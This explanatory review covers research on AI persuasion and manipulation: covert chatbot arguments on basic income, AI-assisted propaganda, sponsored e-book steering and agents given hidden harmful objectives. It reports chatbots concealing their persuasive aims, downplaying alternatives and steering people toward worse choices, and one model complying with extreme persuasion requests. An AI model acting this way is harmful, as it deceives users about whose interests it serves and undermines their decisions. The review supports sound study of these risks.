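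The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of why they persuaded people less than open conversations did. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only people who encountered it, its effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for covert arguments received 2.4 times as many as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

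The covert arguments were probably too brief to have much effect. Sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. This fits the evidence that AI outperformed human experts by writing far more than they did, an advantage a chatbot can't use when it has to hide its attempt to persuade.

Participants partly noticed even these short asides. Those in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), and people didn't use the service any less during the experiment. Still, a company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably annoy more customers.

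A small effect could decide a close election if it reached enough people, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If 10 million voters used a chatbot and it shifted 1% of their votes, that would be 100,000 votes. But they chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, and a chatbot would probably do worse with a presidential race. Still, one experiment on one issue isn't enough to dismiss the risk. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and its users may have trusted it for years instead of weeks.

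### Covert influence operations

Foreign propagandists have fewer scruples than most campaigns and no customers to lose, so if AI persuasion worked easily outside experiments, they should be among the first to succeed with it. OpenAI regularly reports on groups it has caught using ChatGPT for propaganda. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian content farm that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram posted as if from different parts of the world. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese network that campaigned against new data centres in the US. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

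Tadepalli calls covert influence operations that use AI "hilariously ineffective". In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

These reports are limited evidence about persuasion. OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects, and those it misses may be better run. It also sells the tool, so it has a reason to emphasise that misuse is under control. And the operators mostly used AI to write posts and articles, whereas AI's advantage over human experts appeared in one-to-one conversation. A chatbot that befriended people under a false identity would match the experiments more closely and be much harder for outsiders to see.

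### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli's most ambitious argument is that the midterm results show that AI persuasion failed. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

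This inference doesn't work, because a polling error has many possible causes. Pollsters may have reached too few Democrats or misjudged who would turn out. Suppose the polls would have underestimated Democrats by five points without any AI advertisements, and the advertisements won back one point for Republicans. The error would then be four points. It would also be four points if the polls would otherwise have been off by three, and the advertisements put off enough Republican voters to shift the result one point toward Democrats. Nobody knows what the error would have been without AI, so we can't infer from the four points whether AI helped, hurt or did nothing.

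Timing is another problem, because if an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, the change would already have shown up in October's polls. Only changes after the last polls could make Republicans do better than the polls predicted.

The argument also relies on evidence about the wrong technology. Using AI to make a video makes the video cheaper, but it doesn't give the campaign a tireless one-to-one persuader. The campaigns that did use chatbots texted too few people, and got too few replies, for any effect to be visible in a polling average. Even the high scenario above gains only 0.4% of the people texted. A ten-point swing to the party with more AI would have been hard to miss, so the results are evidence against the most extreme predictions, but they are almost no evidence for or against an effect of one point or less.

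Tadepalli's evidence on response rates supports the same conclusion as the argument from polling, and is much stronger. It shows directly that the persuasion fails because most people never begin the conversation.

### Who expects larger effects?

Some people in the industry expect AI persuasion to become far more powerful. Tadepalli quotes a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk worried that many people, possibly including himself, would succumb to it. Vargiu and Nai are more cautious. They think conversational AI could become much more influential than conventional campaign media, but say it is unclear how the experimental effects would change when messages compete and people are free to ignore them.

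Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* gives a different reason for caution: outsiders may not know what campaigns are doing. In 2016, Trump's campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may likewise not become known until 2027 or later. Santalucia told NPR that candidates who use AI texting are reluctant to discuss it. Campaigns' silence is therefore weak evidence about how they use AI, but secrecy can't explain why so few people replied in the cases that are public.

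Simon and Tadepalli expect scarce attention to limit AI's influence. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their time and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a real canvasser first has to get people to listen. Linch shares their doubts about real-world effects, but with "moderate uncertainty".

The sceptics' argument is more convincing for campaigns that contact strangers, because even a more persuasive model can't persuade the 98% or 99% of people who never reply. It is weaker for chatbots that people already consult, where engagement could grow without any effort from a campaign. If large numbers of voters start asking a chatbot whom to vote for, they will be choosing to have the long, open conversation that moved people by 21 points in the experiment, on a topic where they want advice.

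Campaigns could find out much more at little cost. Convos could have randomly given half of its 10,000 Wisconsin respondents a chatbot that argued for Taylor, and the other half one that only explained how and where to vote. If everyone had then answered a short survey about their vote, comparing the two groups would probably have been enough to detect an effect of about 3 percentage points. A third group, with human volunteers typing the replies, would have tested whether AI's advantage over people holds in a real election.

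## Can conversational AI manipulate what people buy?

Conversational AI can change which product people choose, usually without their noticing. In one experiment, people picked an e-book using either a chatbot secretly instructed to promote certain titles or an ordinary search page. Of those who used the chatbot, 61% chose a promoted title, compared with 22% of those who used the search page. No human salesperson took part, so the experiment doesn't show that AI sells better than people. It also gives no reason to think the promoted books were worse than the others.

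Reach is less of an obstacle in shopping than in an election campaign, because the customer starts the conversation and raises the topic, for example by asking a chatbot for a good thriller. Few voters replied to campaigns' chatbots, and the covert chatbot rarely found an opening to argue about basic income. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, 20% of whom show "commercial intent". That would be at least 200 million people a week, although some are probably only browsing.

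Customers also expect impartial help. A voter knows that a campaign's text is partisan, but a shopper may think of a chatbot as an adviser with nothing to sell. The shopper can also buy within minutes, so it matters less if the persuasion fades by next month.

### The e-book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and chose one to receive after the study. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored. The researchers compared five ways of promoting them:

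- **Search placement:** a search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top and no label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot recommended five books at a time and showed the sponsored one first, but described all of them neutrally.
- **Active persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same aim, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
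- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly enough that they wouldn't notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. About 400 people took part in each condition. The detection score in the table is explained below.

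| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (95% CI) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chat raised that share only slightly, and the difference between chat placement and search placement could be due to chance. The chatbot therefore did little to promote the books unless it was instructed to persuade.

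Those instructions raised the number of people who would choose a sponsored book from 268 in every 1,000 with chat placement to 612 with active persuasion. They therefore redirected at least 344 of the 732 people who would otherwise have chosen something else, or 47%. The middle estimate for campaign texting, by contrast, was fewer than three votes per 100,000 people contacted. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the readers had nothing at stake beyond a free book and most probably had no firm favourite, but they show how much easier it is to influence someone who has asked for a recommendation.

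The effect didn't depend on one company's model. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, they could easily have missed a ten-point difference.

Everyone in the experiment had to pick a book, so these figures measure how well a chatbot can redirect a choice. They don't show how many people it could persuade to buy something when they would otherwise have bought nothing.

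### Labels and concealment

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so they may help a fair amount but are very unlikely to cancel an effect of more than 30 points. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues tested labelled and concealed persuasion in a second experiment in February 2026, two weeks after the other three conditions had finished. Comparisons between the two experiments are therefore slightly weaker than comparisons within each one. This matters most for the effect of labels, which was small. Participants in both experiments were recruited in the same way, and the two-week gap is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of concealment.

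Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive and harder to detect. After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased, and those who said yes named the books they thought it had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. With active persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average score of about 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801).

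Some people report bias regardless of what the AI does. With chat placement, 10.7% did, and they often named the wrong books. Compared with that baseline, active persuasion raised suspicion by 11.6 percentage points and concealed persuasion by only 3.9. Concealment removed about two-thirds of the extra suspicion, but also 60% of the extra sponsored choices. A company that wanted to maximize short-term sales would prefer active persuasion, while one that feared being caught might accept fewer sponsored sales.

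Even in the labelled condition, only 39.9% of people reported bias. The rest can't all have missed a warning and a label on every sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion isn't biased if the seller admits to it. The detection score is therefore a poor measure of whether people saw the labels, but their choices show that seeing the labels didn't help much.

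### Underselling the alternatives

The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the other books sound dull. Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to look for 11 tactics in the chats and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. They then compared how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books.

| Tactic | Active persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
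|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | 65 pp more often for sponsored books | 33 pp more often |
| Adding caveats or warnings | 55 pp more often for other books | 38 pp more often |
| Giving a flat, minimal description | 42 pp more often for other books | 8 pp more often |

Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any praise the chatbots gave it. Superlatives and emotional language predicted little, but the chatbots used them for nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to analyse. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer in the active persuasion condition and 29 words longer in the concealment condition. Together, the tactics and the measures of language accounted for over 90% of the difference between the two conditions.

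No one randomly assigned the tactics, so this analysis can't prove that they caused the choices. A reader who seemed keen on a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it. Still, it's plausible that the tactics influenced the choices, because a reader deciding among five books only needs one to sound better than the rest.

Plainly false claims about sponsored books were rare, and only 3 percentage points more common than for other books. Unverifiable claims, such as that critics had loved a book, were much more common. A fact-checker could therefore approve most of what a chatbot said and still miss the bias. To find it, they would have to compare how the chatbot described every book in the list.

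Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. The unlabelled chatbots misled people about whose interests they served, which is enough if manipulation means trickery. If manipulation must also make people's decisions worse, the experiment can't settle the question, because the sponsored books were a random selection from lists of readers' favourites. A real sponsor might pay to promote a book that few people would choose on its merits, or to reach the readers who would enjoy it.

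### A book or a dollar

To test how much participants valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues let them exchange the book for a $1 bonus. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same exchange again.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Change after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | −1.2 pp (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
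| Active persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people valued the books the chatbots had talked them into about as much as others valued books they had found by searching. That conclusion is reasonable, but the conviction wasn't strong. Over 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that would have cost them several times as much, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.

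The researchers had predicted that chatbots would make people keener to keep their books, but they found no clear evidence of this, which limits what we can conclude about sales. Even so, if people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23% of participants would have kept a sponsored book after active persuasion (0.612 × 0.376), compared with 7% after search placement (0.224 × 0.331). Most of the sponsor's gain would come at the expense of other books.

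Learning about the sponsorship changed few minds. After active persuasion, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept it, while five switched from the dollar to the book. The drop in people keeping their book was just as large in the labelled condition, where people already knew which books were sponsored. Being told that they had taken part in a study of AI manipulation may have put people off more than the sponsorship did. The drop was smaller after search placement, but fewer people there had a sponsored book to give up.

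After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price instead. Participants had therefore made their choices expecting to receive a book.

### Choices that were worse by design

In an earlier experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations and rate four choices in each, before and after talking to GPT-4o. One choice was clearly best, and the other three were meant to be harmful in different ways.

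Some participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The harmful options were a product that was over budget, a cheap one with an expensive subscription, and one that resembled a scam. Other participants decided how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Their harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden objective. It earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the best one. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the participant's personality scores. The table shows how often participants moved to a harmful option or to the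 best one.

| AI agent | Financial: to harmful | Financial: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different rates of harmful financial shifts, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the one with a hidden objective. The table's figures are probably right, because they match the 49.4% average the paper reports for all three agents. By either set of figures, the hidden objective made harmful shifts far more common.

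In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the hidden objective increased harmful shifts about as much for financial decisions as for emotional ones, by 33 and 30 points compared with the neutral agent. They conclude that people are more easily swayed on financial decisions, but people talking to the neutral agent also made more harmful shifts on those decisions.

The AI was no more effective with a list of tactics than with only a hidden objective, so anyone who can write a one-line instruction may be able to produce a manipulative assistant. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial conversations, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback when the agent had only a hidden objective, compared with 28.9% when it also had the tactics. But the percentages imply groups of about 38 people, so the difference is between five people and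 11. Most people found even the manipulative agents helpful.

Unlike the e-book study, this experiment included options that were worse for the customer, but its choices had no real consequences. Participants were choosing for an imaginary person with an imaginary budget, and someone who would trust a chatbot about a hypothetical weight-loss drug might check before taking a real one. The neutral agent's results also give reason to be cautious about the measure. More than a quarter of financial decisions became harmful after a conversation with an AI that was trying to help, so some of the bad options must have looked quite sensible.

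The scam-like option makes the experiment indirectly relevant to fraud. It was an unusually cheap product with few or no reviews, which people could only pre-order from the supplier's website. The overall rates combine it with the expensive product and the subscription, so 61.4% is not the share of people who would fall for a scam. A real fraudster also has to contact the victim, unless the victim comes across the fraud while shopping, and then get them to send money.

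### Human sellers and larger purchases

Neither experiment included a human seller, and a good bookseller with the same instructions might also have steered most customers to the sponsored titles. The closest comparison is the field trial of the sales agent Javo, which converted about as many website visitors as the sites' own chat staff. The trial also involved larger sums, since it covered holiday resorts and furniture shops where the average order was above $500, but the reported comparison with staff combines the different kinds of site.

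If AI sellers talk people into buying things they don't want, returns and complaints should rise. Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, reports that both stayed within limits set before the trial, as did unsupported claims about products. According to Tannenbaum's summary of an independent trial, a retail platform's chatbot also raised sales without increasing returns. This is mildly reassuring about shops that want repeat customers. But Javo's developers had trained it not to invent discounts or product claims, so its record is weak evidence about a seller who wants to get rid of bad stock.

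The quiz experiment is still the best comparison of how well AI and humans steer people towards a worse option. In it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people to choose wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did. But those humans weren't trained sellers, and a quiz question has a right answer, which a choice of sofa usually doesn't.

Researchers could fairly easily extend the e-book experiment by giving experienced booksellers the same catalogue, instructions and chat window as the AI, and paying them a commission on sponsored titles. They could also sponsor only books with poor ratings and ask people to spend their own money. The results would show whether AI is better than salespeople at selling people things they will regret buying.

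### Do chatbots try to sell without being told to?

General-purpose chatbots seem to do little selling by default. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched the first replies of older GPT models in 56 conversations where people said they wanted to buy something. Words of recommendation appeared in 24 replies and qualifications such as "it depends" in 32. No reply contained phrases like "add to cart" or "book a demo". The search would miss any sales pitch that used other words, and with 56 conversations the true rate of replies containing such phrases could be as high as 6%.

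In a test with five invented products, Tannenbaum told a small OpenAI model to act as a sales representative. It proposed a next step towards a purchase in all five cases, compared with two when told to be a general assistant. In each role it clearly recommended the right product only three times, and some replies included offers the seller had not authorised. Five cases are too few to estimate anything, but the result fits the e-book experiment, in which models described books evenly until they were told to promote some of them.

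Customers normally can't see an assistant's instructions. Someone who has used an impartial chatbot for months couldn't easily tell if its operator had added a line about sponsored products yesterday.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the rules for the test:

- Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and appear separately from them with a "sponsored" label.
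- Only adults on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan see ads.
- Ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.
- Advertisers can't read people's chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

ChatGPT chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user's settings allow, past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a person wants over several messages before an auction decides which ad to show. The choice of ad can therefore be highly personalized even if the answer above it is impartial.

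ChatGPT advertising has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google also shows ads inside its AI-generated answers, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026).

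If OpenAI follows its rules, its ordinary ads are much closer to the placement conditions in the e-book experiment than to active persuasion. The ads are even more separate from the chatbot's recommendations than the sponsored books were, because those books appeared in the chatbot's own list. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect these ads to be unusually persuasive.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business. A Korean news report, 최 (2026), *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, adds that these conversations are clearly labelled and separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. This resembles labelled persuasion, in which 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book. But someone who clicks on an ad to talk to a company's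 agent has a much better idea of whose interests the agent serves than a reader who sees a small label in a list of recommendations.

A 2026 study by Farmer and Harding, cited by Tannenbaum, found that clear signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans. This is consistent with the weak effect of labels on book choices, because a person can accept a sponsored product when it is free and still refuse to pay much for it.

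Outsiders can't easily check whether ads influence answers. In March, OpenAI reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed ads. These are poor measures of impartiality, because people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust. In the e-book experiment, people rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both neutral placement and active persuasion. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and measure how often and how favourably it mentions that company's products compared with those of rivals that don't advertise.

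Brands can also get paid content into a chatbot's answers without buying ads from the chatbot company. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes how *TIME* magazine creates articles for AI systems to read, including sponsored information. When a chatbot combines such content with other material into a recommendation, any "sponsored" label can disappear. The AI search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked *TIME*'s sponsored content from influencing its models.

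## When does persuasive skill become a manipulation risk, and what limits it?

Persuasive skill does little harm by itself. For a fraudster to steal someone's savings using a chatbot, the model has to comply, the victim has to keep replying, the messages have to misstate or hide something important, and the victim has to make a payment that is hard to undo. The fraud fails if any of these steps fails. Experiments have tested some of the steps far more thoroughly than others.

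| Step | What the experiments tell us |
|---|---|
| Someone has a motive | Nothing, because researchers supplied the goal |
| The model complies | Models argued for policies, charities and products when told to |
| A person listens | Little, because most participants were paid to |
| The message is false or hides its purpose | People were poor at noticing false claims and hidden sales goals |
| The person makes a costly decision | Little, because the stakes were small or imaginary |

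Evidence that criminals want persuasive AI has to come from outside the laboratory, and there is plenty. In its February 2026 report on misuse, OpenAI describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's. One network approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine by replying to their social media posts about golf. Better writing doesn't prove that the scams took more money.

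Evidence about costly decisions will probably stay indirect, because no ethics board would let researchers persuade people to give up their savings. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind give this as the main reason their experiments measured effects well short of serious harm.

### Measuring manipulation directly

Akbulut and colleagues ran studies on public policy, investing and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an initial view, learned more about the subject and then gave a final view. In the investing studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between a fast-acting supplement with possible side effects and a gentler one.

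The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of learning more. One group read cards that favoured one side. Another talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was instructed not to invent information or deceive. The last group talked to the same model with instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of people who switched sides among those who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

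| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the AI to manipulate clearly increased switching only on health. On policy and investing, the gaps were three points and could be due to chance. An ordinary-looking instruction to promote one fund worked almost as well as an instruction to manipulate, so a rule against openly manipulative instructions would miss much of the problem.

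In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) highlights that the AI was least effective on health, partly because the health cards were unusually effective. They took the form of reviews by other users, and 46% of opponents switched after reading them. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because Gemini's safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

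The AI had less influence on what people did with money. In the investing studies, 60–62% of people who talked to the AI staked some of a small bonus on their chosen mix of funds, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. But people could stake the bonus on a mix the AI had argued against, so these figures measure confidence in their choice more than willingness to follow the AI's advice. On policy and health, the AI had no clear effect on whether people gave up part of their bonus.

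These results don't show that anyone made a worse choice. Neither fund was clearly the wrong one to pick, and the AI promoted the steady fund in some conversations and the risky fund in others.

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI that was only given a goal. Although the first AI used these tactics more than three times as often, the two produced nearly the same amount of switching.

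These tactics became more common when the model had a hidden goal, even without instructions to manipulate. In simulated conversations, where a second AI played the participant, they appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model was helping someone decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate.

Some tactics may also backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. But individual tactics weren't randomly assigned, so the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when it met resistance. The researchers also didn't correct these results for multiple comparisons.

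The counts of tactics are rough. The AI that looked for them classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts agreed even less with laypeople, at −0.05. A regulator can't easily limit something that trained judges don't recognise consistently, so philosophers' failure to agree on a definition of manipulation is also a practical problem.

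A company also cannot assume that results from one country apply to others. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on policy and health, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing views less often.

### Can people tell when a persuader is wrong?

In the expert comparison, people could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the person being persuaded felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, which means the two measures shared 0.25% of their variation.

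People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned more, and this link was as strong as the one for accurate claims. Both kinds of claim were about equally associated with persuasion. These are only associations, since no one randomly assigned false claims, but they give no sign that people filtered out the errors.

Measurement error probably hides some ability to detect falsehood. The automated fact-checker makes mistakes, and a single rating is a crude record of someone's suspicions. A standard correction is:

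True correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures had a reliability of only 0.5 (an invented figure), the true correlation would be 0.05/0.5, or 0.10, which is still very weak. People might do better when their own money is at stake and they have time to look things up, but a rapid chat about the state pension age gives them little reason or opportunity to check.

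If listeners can't detect false claims, they can't punish a persuader for making them. An invented statistic then helps the persuader about as much as a real one and takes less effort to produce. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the AI.

Developers decide how to train a model, while the campaign or company that deploys it writes its instructions. In the policy experiments, models instructed to use the same strategy still varied widely in accuracy. The *Science* study of 19 models showed that instructing a model to use more facts can make it less accurate, so a campaign can't excuse a false claim by saying it never asked for one. Developers have much less control once someone has downloaded a model and can retrain it.

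### Who would gain influence?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Wealthy companies, campaigns and governments could get the best systems first and use them in place of the professionals they now employ. Or, if everyone has access, power could shift to the developers, who can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. If the leading models would produce arguments for only one side of a referendum, the other side couldn't solve this by spending more on the same models.

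Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and the policy results give this some support. An organisation with no persuaders could gain the AI's full effect, while one with professional canvassers would gain less than half as much. AI would narrow the gap in skill but not in reach, which is the main constraint on campaigns, because the richer organisation could still pay to start many more conversations.

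Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that AI could leave people better informed, because it persuades by supplying so much information. That depends on what the AI replaces. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than five for a coached debater. If 20% of each persuader's claims were false (an invented figure), someone talking to the AI would hear more true claims and more false ones, about 30 and seven, compared with about four and one from the debater.

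The listener may well be better off if that conversation replaces a misleading attack advertisement, but is probably worse off if it replaces a careful newspaper article. If they would otherwise have heard nothing about the issue, whether they benefit depends on what they remember, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may be unable to pick out what matters from a rapid stream of claims.

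The effect on power also depends on what AI replaces. If it mostly replaces professional persuaders hired by large organisations, those organisations will save money and gain some influence, but influence will spread if AI mostly gives a voice to groups that had no persuaders. Researchers have not yet measured who uses persuasive AI or what their audiences would otherwise have seen, and they would need both to tell which is happening.

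### AI labels

Labelling AI-written text is the best-tested safeguard, and it does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that the author was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

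The messages moved people by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +2.0. Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, so people hadn't simply ignored it.

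Older participants were an exception, responding about 3 points less to a message labelled as AI-written than to the same message labelled as human-written. This doesn't show that an AI label would protect older people in practice, because the alternative there is usually no label.

The experiment has other limits. Gallegos and colleagues collected the data in 2024, chose issues on which few people had strong views, corrected factual errors in the messages and called the AI an "expert". A plainer label on a dubious message might have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, but people's opinion of an argument does not reliably predict whether it changes their mind.

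Labels do seem to work on images. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they reduced belief in a post's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if the event happened, while an argument about drug imports can be equally good whoever wrote it.

Labels could even do harm. The Debrief reports on research in which disclosing that AI was involved made true information less credible and misinformation more credible. If that finding holds up, labeling both would make people worse at judging what is true. People also can't tell from a label which claims are false.

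Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them looks more promising than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, this disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. But sponsorship labels had little effect on which e-books people chose, so disclosing a motive isn't a dependable defence either.

### Checking accuracy and refusing requests

Accuracy checks can help where people can't detect false claims, and the technology for them exists. Hackenburg and colleagues used their automated fact-checker only to measure accuracy, not to correct persuaders. A developer could run a similar tool on messages before they are sent, or on a sample of a campaign's conversations afterwards.

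Such checks would make persuasion more honest but not necessarily weaker, because an AI might be about as persuasive with each false claim replaced by a true one. The checks would also miss one-sided selection of facts, which is how the shopping chatbots steered people while making very few plainly false claims.

Developers can also train models to refuse almost all requests for persuasion on extreme topics. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards.

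Refusal works best when the request itself is clearly harmful, and most requests for persuasion aren't. A charity and a fraudster may both ask for a moving appeal on behalf of hungry children, and the request doesn't show where the money will go. Other requests, such as one for an argument to raise the pension age, are ordinary politics. A developer that refused all such requests would block legitimate campaigners, while one that refused selectively would be using the power over public debate that Hackenburg and colleagues worry about.

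### Identity checks and speed limits

Platforms could make it harder for AI to reach people by checking who is behind each account. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that authentication will limit AI's reach and become stricter, but they didn't test this. Identity checks might have stopped the Zurich team from posing as a trauma counsellor on Reddit. They wouldn't stop a verified person from posting AI-written arguments, or a chatbot from influencing people who have chosen to consult it.

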